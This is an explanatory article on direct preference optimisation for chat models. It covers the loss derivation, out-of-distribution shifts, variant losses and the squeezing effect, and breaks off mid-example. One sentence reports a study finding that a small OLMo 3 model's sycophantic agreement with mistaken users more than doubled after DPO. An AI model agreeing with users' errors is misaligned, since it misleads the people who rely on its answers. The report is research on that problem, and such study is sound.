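# Direct preference optimisation and how well it generalises to out-of-distribution tasks in chat models

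## What is preference training, and what does out of distribution mean?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has labelled one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and many developers of open chat models now use it. The pairs cover only a small part of what people ask a chat model, so DPO can work well on questions like those in the pairs but have little effect on other questions, or make the answers to them worse.

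### From a pretrained model to a chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. This stage, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned many facts, but it is awkward to talk to because it may respond to a question with more questions in the same style instead of an answer.

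Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. But SFT only shows the model what to do, and nothing in the data marks one answer as worse than another.

Preference training adds that comparison through preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For the prompt "Write two sentences about Marie Curie," the chosen answer might say that she was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The rejected answer might be just as fluent but say that she was born in Paris and won the prize three times. The label for which answer is better can come from a paid annotator, a language model acting as judge, or a rule of thumb. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe using such a rule of thumb to train OLMo 3,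 a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took many chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, and assumed that the larger model's answers were better.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to prompts, until differences in score predict the labels. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. Then the chat model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored well. PPO trains an extra network to estimate what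 score to expect, while GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

Without a constraint, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. A policy that moves far enough from those answers can produce text that scores high but reads badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for diverging from it. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a number called beta. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the policy from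 collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

DPO keeps the reference model and beta but drops the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The original version is offline, meaning the pairs are fixed before training starts. Online versions build new pairs during training from the current policy's answers.

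A chat model gains most of its abilities before preference training begins, and pretraining takes far more time and data than the stages that follow it. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions, and about nine days for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together. The DPO stage for the step-by-step reasoning version used 200,000 prompts, while pretraining used about 5.5 trillion tokens of text.

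### What counts as out of distribution

A preference dataset contains prompts from a distribution p(x), answers to each prompt from a distribution q(y | x), and judgements by a person or model about which answer is better. A test case is in-distribution if the process that produced the dataset could also have produced it, even if that exact question never came up in training. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if at least one of p, q and the standard of judgement has changed.

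To decide whether a task is out of distribution, we compare it only with the preference data. Pretraining on a large part of the web covers subjects as varied as cookery, case law and football, so hardly any sensible question would be out of distribution if we counted that data too.

Prompt shift is a change in p, where the task stays the same but the inputs come from a different source. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested shifts from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusals of cybercrime requests to requests about violence. They count engineering to cooking as a near shift, since both sets of questions come from Reddit and look alike. The definition doesn't specify how different the inputs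 must be, so two studies can both report "OOD" results for shifts of very different sizes.

Response shift is a change in q, and it can happen even when the prompts stay the same. For example, models from another family, Qwen 3, wrote both answers in many of OLMo 3's preference pairs. If the trained OLMo model ranks two of its own answers to a training prompt, it is comparing text from a source that those pairs never contained. Response shift also occurs during offline training, because the policy changes while the stored answers stay fixed. Rafailov and colleagues tried to reduce a related mismatch when they had no access to the model that wrote the stored answers. They first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to that unknown source.

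A new task changes the prompt, the response and the standard for judging it all at once. Suppose developers train a model on pairs of biographies, always preferring the one with more correct claims, and then ask it, "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" The prompt is now a short factual question, the answer is one word instead of several paragraphs, and it is judged as right or wrong rather than as better or worse than another answer. Both tasks draw on facts stored in the model, which is the reason to hope for some transfer between them.

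### Failing to gain, and losing

A pretrained model may have been able to name Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso before anyone trained it on biographies. Chat models already have some skill at nearly every task that people call "unrelated", whereas in the textbook case of generalisation, a system starts with no skill at the new task and so can't get worse at it. Training on biographies may raise a chat model's score on short questions, lower it, or leave it unchanged, and researchers can only tell which by comparing scores on the same test from before and after training.

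Such losses are called an alignment tax, and they are not unique to DPO. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists persistent drops on benchmarks among the drawbacks of RLHF. Unplanned changes can also affect how a model responds more than what it knows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with a mistaken user, more than doubled after the DPO stage.

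Whether training appears to improve a model also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chat model scored 23.7 after SFT, 28.5 after DPO and 25.0 after the final round of reinforcement learning. The finished model recalls slightly more than the SFT version but less than the DPO version, so comparing only the first and last scores would hide most of the gain from DPO.

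### The measurements

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer, often one that a person wrote. A win rate of 50 per cent means the judge prefers each equally often. The judge is usually another language model, which is about as reliable as another human rater in the available checks. Karouzos and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 62 to 80 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 69 to 77 per cent of the time.

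The result depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, though. When Rafailov and colleagues told GPT-4 only to choose the summary that better covered the important points, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47 per cent of the time. When they also told it to consider which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time, and human raters did so 58 per cent of the time. Under the simpler instructions, GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people preferred.

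A judge can also miss a shift entirely. In the cooking test, after engineering questions, models often answered as an engineer would, discussing heat and fat, and the standard judge did not treat this as a fault. A second judge, instructed to penalise the mismatch, lowered their win rates by three to four points.

The generalisation gap is the score in the training domain minus the score in the new one. It sounds like a measure of how badly a model transfers, and it often isn't. Here are some invented win rates:

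| | Training domain | New domain | Gap | Change in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45 | 45 | 0 | |
| Model A | 85 | 55 | 30 | +10 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 5 | +10 |
| Model C | 42 | 40 | 2 | −5 |

Model A has by far the largest gap, entirely because of its high score in the training domain. It does much better than model B there and equally well in the new domain. Model C has the smallest gap of the trained models, but it is the only one that training made worse.

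Real results can look much like rows A and B. In a summarisation test by Karouzos and colleagues, a DPO model won 89.87 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts, the training domain, and 58.09 per cent on news articles. A GRPO model won 62.57 and 58.78 per cent. The gap was about 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO, though the two models scored almost the same on news. Domains also differ in how hard the comparison answers are to beat. Before any fine-tuning, the same model won 44.97 per cent on Reddit posts and 15.96 per cent on news, a 29-point gap that preference training did not cause.

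Ranking accuracy is the percentage of held-back preference pairs for which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The model doesn't generate any text in this test. A reward model gives the score directly. For a policy trained with DPO, the score is the implicit reward, which is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. In *MINT* (2026), which applied DPO to emotional-support conversations, accuracy on 224 held-back pairs rose from near chance to about 84 per cent. Those pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the figure measures in-distribution accuracy. Ranking the better answer higher also doesn't guarantee that the policy will write it.

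FActScore, one of two quite different measures of factual accuracy, suits long texts such as biographies. It breaks the text into individual claims, checks each against a source such as an encyclopedia, and gives the share that the source supports. A biography with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 80 per cent, but so does one with four out of five, so it helps to look at the number of claims as well.

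Closed-book question answering tests a model on short questions with known answers, without documents or a search engine, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The same benchmark can be run with or without search, so readers can't tell from its name whether a test was closed-book. SimpleQA, for example, is a set of short factual questions, but the scores around 80 that Ettinger and colleagues list for OLMo 3 come from a model with web search. They measured stored knowledge separately, without tools.

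### Where DPO stands in current recipes

DPO is common among developers who publish their methods, but they seldom use it alone. OLMo 3's training applies DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on a stronger model's answers made their reasoning model worse, while the same answers helped when paired with much weaker ones for DPO. They also found that reinforcement learning never produced worse final results when it started from the DPO model instead of the SFT model.

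Other teams put DPO at or near the end of training. The reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, go through SFT, then GRPO, then online DPO, while the ordinary chat versions skip GRPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order for two Swiss models, the smaller of which has an extra stage that trains it towards a published charter of values. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also adds online DPO as an alignment step. Mistral's online version uses a separate reward model to rank two fresh answers at every step, although DPO was supposed to make a reward model unnecessary. Smaller projects still use offline DPO. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model for European Portuguese on 478,000 ready-made pairs, which took 12 hours on 64 processors.

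Some of the larger open models are trained another way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields with SFT and GRPO, then training a single model to match the specialists on answers that the single model writes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also relies on distillation from several teachers. It is hard to know how widely the strongest closed models use DPO, since their makers publish little about how they train them.

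An experiment that applies only DPO to a fine-tuned model therefore isolates DPO's effect, but it does not reproduce all the training that a typical 2026 chat model receives.

The first question Rafailov and colleagues list for later work is how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward model. Their evidence came from a single test on news articles, and their models had at most six billion parameters. Three years later, *Large Language Models* still describes the evidence on DPO's generalisation as preliminary.

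## How does DPO change a model from pairs of answers?

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF and uses algebra to remove the two parts that are hardest to run, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The resulting loss, which is the number that training minimises, depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers in each pair.

### From a reward to a loss

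In the formulas, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so the formulas use their natural logarithms. A log-probability of −20 is a probability of about two in a billion.

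Rafailov and colleagues begin with the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is an answer's hidden reward, the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

```
σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Because the predicted preferences depend only on this difference, adding five points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change them. The derivation later depends on this property.

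RLHF's objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

```
average of r(x, y)  −  β × KL(π ‖ ref)
```

For any reward function, an exact formula gives the best policy, π*:

```
π*(y | x) = ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Each answer starts from its reference probability and gains or loses according to its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, substitute this formula into the objective, which for one prompt becomes

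```
β log Z(x)  −  β × KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

In this invented example, a prompt has only three possible answers. The last three columns give each answer's probability under the best policy for different values of β.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
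|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets the reward decide almost everything.

With three answers, Z(x) is a short sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute it for a real prompt. RLHF gets around this by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

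```
r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / ref(y | x) )  +  β log Z(x)
```

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. The chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, y_w, to the rejected one, y_l, now depends only on probabilities that language models can compute.

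The best policy is still unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the labels in the dataset as well as possible. For this it uses the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It helps to have a short name for the change that training has made to an answer's log-probability:

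```
s(y) = log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x)

DPO loss = −log σ( β s(y_w) − β s(y_l) ),   averaged over all pairs
```

The quantity β s(y) is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form doesn't limit which preferences DPO can express. Any reward function can be written in exactly one way as β s(y) plus an amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero.

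For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and the reference model, four numbers in total. It computes them from the stored answers, without generating new ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts two models in memory for DPO and four for RLHF with PPO.

### What one update does

The gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For one pair it is

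```
−β × σ( β s(y_l) − β s(y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]
```

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The weight σ(β s(y_l) − β s(y_w)) sets this strength and equals the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is the better one. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every weight is 0.5 and every loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make a model degenerate.

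Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already changed one pair as follows:

| | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | s(y) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20 | −19 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Rejected | −18 | −20 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3. The predicted chance of the correct label is σ(0.3), or 0.574, which gives a loss of about 0.554 and a weight of about 0.426. The next update from this pair will therefore be a little weaker than the first. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if both answers had become less likely, as long as the rejected one had fallen three units further.

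The policy has changed more than the loss suggests. The rejected answer was about seven times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, and the chosen one is now nearly three times as likely under the policy. Yet the formula gives the label a probability of only 57 per cent. To reach 73 per cent with β at 0.1, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has to shift by a factor of about 22,000 from its value under the reference model. With β at 0.5, a factor of about seven is enough. β therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, even though the DPO loss contains no explicit KL term. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

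### When is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share the same best policy, given certain assumptions about people, the model and the data.

DPO assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. Such scores can't describe a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF often still have the same best policy in such cases. This holds whenever some finite set of rewards fits the data best, even if the fit is poor. A failure of the assumption is therefore more a reason to doubt the goal of both methods than to choose one over the other. In a toy problem with four possible answers, DPO favoured one that beat a second answer 99 per cent of the time but lost to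 each of the other two 75 per cent of the time, even though another answer beat every rival 75 per cent of the time.

The proof also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately, as if the policy were a table. In a neural network, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other answers, and the network may not be able to reach the ideal policy.

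Finally, the data must cover the answers that matter. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers in which the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose the loss is lowest when the first is three times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 then give the same loss as 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, although the second policy nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. The example uses their own loss, described below, but DPO's loss has the same problem because it depends on the same ratio. RLHF has a single best policy here, because its reward model assigns some score to the third answer, though that score may be wrong, and the KL penalty applies to that answer directly.

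DPO's derivation gives no guarantee for prompts outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues prove their formula for the best policy only for prompts in the data, and the loss has no term for any others. Training can change the model's answers to new prompts through the shared weights, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether those answers get better or worse. RLHF has no guarantee on new prompts either, but it can train on prompts without labelled pairs because the reward model scores the answers. The PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues compared with DPO was trained this way.

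### Losses that keep the reference model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to stop DPO from overfitting when labels look certain. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large β is. Real preferences are rarely so uniform, but most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, and one judgement out of one looks like certainty. RLHF is partly protected because its reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly and never produces infinite scores. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

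```
IPO loss = ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2β) )²
```

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap s(y_w) − s(y_l) is 5. The gap in the worked example is 3, so the IPO loss is 4 and training would widen the gap. If the gap were 8, IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it with ever smaller updates. In simulations that used three possible answers and one comparison per pair, but no language model, DPO always ended up giving all the probability to the winner, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

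Because IPO aims for a fixed shift from the reference model, it can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected answer more likely, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. For example, if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 6 units of log-probability, a target shift of 5 isn't enough to reverse the order. IPO also limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so each answer's own probability can still drift far from its starting value.

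Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does away with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to use simple good-or-bad labels, which are cheaper and easier to collect than comparisons. They took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each answer has its own loss:

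```
good answer:  λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β ( s(y) − z₀ ) ) ]
bad answer:   λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β ( z₀ − s(y) ) ) ]
```

The reference point z₀ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To keep the compute low, KTO pairs prompts in a batch with answers to other prompts, averages s(y) over these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. The weights λ_D and λ_U let good and bad answers count differently, which helps when a dataset has many more of one kind. Both are 1 by default.

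DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong, including mislabelled pairs, whereas KTO's updates shrink towards zero for answers that are either very wrong or very right. This protects KTO from bad labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also skip hard but correct examples. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, its score on school mathematics problems rose from 39.0 to 53.5 with KTO and to 40.0 with DPO. They still conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

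### Losses without a reference model

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) came from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that human translations were often a poor model to imitate. One automatic scorer rated a 13-billion-parameter model's translations into English above the human ones 73 per cent of the time. They collected three translations of each sentence, from a person, GPT-4 and their own model, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. Even the rejected translation was often good, and the aim was to teach the model to avoid small flaws. To save memory and time, they replaced the reference model with a uniform one that gives all answers the same probability, so that it cancels out of the formula. They then added an SFT term to keep the policy close to the chosen translations:

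```
CPO loss = −log σ( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) )  −  log π(y_w | x)
```

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model only on chosen answers and saw the probability of the rejected answers rise as well. SFT teaches the general style of a chat answer, which good and bad answers share. ORPO adds a penalty to correct for this:

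```
ORPO loss = −log p(y_w)  −  λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )
```

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and odds(y) is p(y) / (1 − p(y)). A mean probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so those models learn mostly by imitation. ORPO can start from a pretrained model, without a separate SFT stage.

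Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) addresses a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way a model writes. Return to the worked example and suppose that the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −19. The implicit rewards are 0 and −0.1, so DPO ranks the pair correctly. But the policy is still almost three times as likely to write the rejected answer, because the reference model favoured it so strongly. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), such disagreements are common in DPO. SimPO removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

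```
SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )
```

The symbol |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. If both answers in the example have ten tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are −2.0 and −1.9, and SimPO treats the pair as wrongly ranked. *MDPO* (2025) explains that dividing by length is meant to stop the model from drifting towards longer but worse answers. The margin γ sets how far ahead the chosen answer should be.

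The SimPO and CPO losses don't contain a reference model, so β only scales the difference between the answers and no longer controls the distance from a reference. Its values therefore aren't comparable with DPO's. *SimPO* (2024) reports that a β of 10, a hundred times DPO's usual value, worked better in some settings. The paper also notes that how much memory is saved by removing the reference model depends on how developers implement DPO. They can run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and then remove it from memory.

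### Changing where the pairs come from

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) mainly changes the data. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that the best pairs for estimating the ideal policy would contain answers from that policy, whereas DPO usually learns from answers from other models. Nobody can sample from the ideal policy directly, but its formula allows an approximation.

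They first train a separate reward model on human preferences. The SFT model then writes 64 answers to each prompt, and RSO accepts each one with probability

```
e^( ( r(x, y) − r_max ) / β )
```

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. With β at 0.5, the setting they used, an answer one point below the best has a 14 per cent chance of acceptance. This keeps some variety while favouring high scores. RSO selects eight answers in this way, and the reward model labels pairs of them. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO's loss or with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen answer has a large enough lead.

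RSO reduces the response shift between the stored answers and those the trained policy will write, though the pairs stay fixed after sampling. It also brings back the reward model that DPO removed. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that comparing two answers is easier to learn than writing a good one. RSO did better than DPO in their tests on summarisation and dialogue, but their reward model had 11 billion parameters and the policy only 770 million, so some of the gain may have come from the reward model's larger size.

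## Why can DPO make answers likelier that nobody preferred?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can keep falling while both answers become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 13. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.8 and the loss is about 0.371, down from 0.693 at the start of training, even though the chosen answer is now less than 1 per cent as likely as before.

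The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so if both answers in a preference pair become less likely, some other answers must become likelier. Any exact wording is very unlikely to begin with, so each answer in the pair has little probability to lose. But similarly worded answers usually become less likely too, and together they can make up much of what the model used to write. The lost probability may go to better, equally good or terrible answers, and the pair contains no information about which.

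### An answer that the data leave out

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) uses a small example to argue that DPO is more prone to this problem than RLHF with PPO. In the example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
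| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability. If the policy gives the preferred answer probability a and the other probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest when b is zero, for any a above zero. So if a is 0.1, the remaining 0.9 can go to an answer that nobody compared with anything, even one the reference model never gives. PPO can't give any probability to an answer the reference model never gives, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

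The three-answer example completes Xu and colleagues' proof that the policies PPO can reach, using a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, are only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. They first show that every such PPO policy minimises the loss, which follows from DPO's derivation. The example then shows that some policies minimise the loss but can't be reached by PPO.

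This second half of the proof depends on the zero in the table. A language model turns raw scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that never gives exactly zero. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead. The policy with 0.9 on the third answer still minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can now reach it too, because no pair includes the third answer and the data therefore don't determine its reward. With β at 0.1, a reward model that scored the third answer about 0.54 points above the first would lead RLHF to the same policy. Once the reference model gives every answer some probability, the two sets of policies are identical, so the theorem no longer distinguishes the methods.

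The methods still differ in training, as they did in the similar example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. RLHF gives the third answer a score and a KL penalty, but offline DPO gives it neither, so under DPO the answer's final probability depends on where training started and how the updates spread through the model's weights.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small test without any zeros. They set up eight prompts and eight possible answers, with one best answer for each prompt, and trained small neural networks on a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best answers.

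The test shows that DPO can make an unseen answer likelier, but it doesn't show that the chosen answer became less likely. If the rejected answer starts out likelier than the chosen one, lowering its probability can free enough for every other answer to become likelier. The networks were also far simpler than a language model, and the highlighted rise is a single case.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, propose that when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the probability that moves goes to whichever answer was most likely before. They call this the squeezing effect.

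It follows from the way softmax works. To lower the log-probability of one option, a gradient step of size η changes the logits like this:

```
the option being lowered:   logit − η × (1 − its probability)
every other option:         logit + η × its probability
```

Of the other options, the most likely one gets the largest boost. Because logits act as exponents, even a modest difference in boost matters. The table shows the result for four invented options, with a step of size 2.

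| Option | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A | After lowering D and raising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

D's probability starts at only 0.01, but lowering it raises A's by 0.17. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which the update doesn't target. Lowering A, the most likely option, has a much milder effect, and the other three all become more likely.

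Ren and Sutherland prove that, for softmax with fixed inputs, when training pushes one option down, that option always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. The rest can rise or fall, depending on the starting probabilities. The more the model already favours one option, the more likely all the others are to fall. Language models often strongly favour one next token, so this case is common.

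Offline DPO is especially prone to this problem because its rejected answers often come from people or other models, and the policy may already give them very low probability. The weight in the DPO gradient doesn't prevent the problem, because it depends on how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not on how likely the answers are. A rejected answer that was very unlikely before training still starts with the full weight of 0.5. In the example that opened this section, the weight was still 0.31 after the rejected answer had fallen by 13 units.

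*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds the same weakness. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already identifies as bad. Their loss is small, but DPO often leaves their gradients too large. The paper concludes that these gradients cause the problem and that it isn't inherent in preference training.

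To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely. The chosen answers often rose in probability at first and then fell, so their probability depends on how long training lasts.

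Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability by looking at the most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because each is predicted from the chosen answer's preceding words, not from the previous most likely tokens. But the rise shows that the model's predictions became far more concentrated. They suggest that this could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after DPO.

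They also tested the explanation by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely answers, making the rejected answers likelier before DPO should weaken it. They fine-tuned one model on both chosen and rejected answers, then applied DPO as usual. The likelihood of other answers fell more slowly than in the ordinary version. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated this model's answers above the ordinary version's 69 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60 per cent of the time.

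### Why squeezing alone can't make the chosen answer fall

The calculation for D leaves out the half of the DPO update that raises the chosen answer. The last column of the table adds it, with B as the chosen answer. B rises from 0.25 to 0.71, and A, which gained so much when only D was lowered, drops to 0.23.

Raising B subtracts η times each other option's probability from that option's logit, and lowering D adds the same amount back. The two changes cancel, so B's logit rises by η, D's falls by η, and A's and C's stay the same. B therefore gains on every other option. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen answer can never lose probability in this setting, where each answer is one token and the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. Ren and Sutherland agree that the two changes cancel when the contexts are identical.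 Any fall in the chosen answer's probability must therefore come from something the table leaves out.

One possible explanation is that the contexts differ. Suppose the chosen answer begins "She grew up in Warsaw, where her father taught physics" and the rejected one begins "She grew up in Paris, where her father taught physics". At the name of the city, the two updates act on the same softmax and cancel as in the table. After that, each answer's words are predicted from a different context, one containing "Warsaw" and the other "Paris". Lowering the probability of "physics" in the "Paris" context has no matching increase in that context, so squeezing can occur there. The effect can then spread to the chosen answer because both contexts use the same weights.

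The other possibility can occur even when each answer is a single token. Real training also changes the network's internal representation of the prompt, which affects the logits of all tokens at once.

Here is an invented example. Suppose one number in the representation measures how negative the reply should be. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "No" and 1.5 to the logit of "Never", and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Yes". Training prefers "No" to "Never", and the easiest way to widen the gap between them is to lower this number. If it falls by 2, the probabilities change as follows:

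| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.75 |

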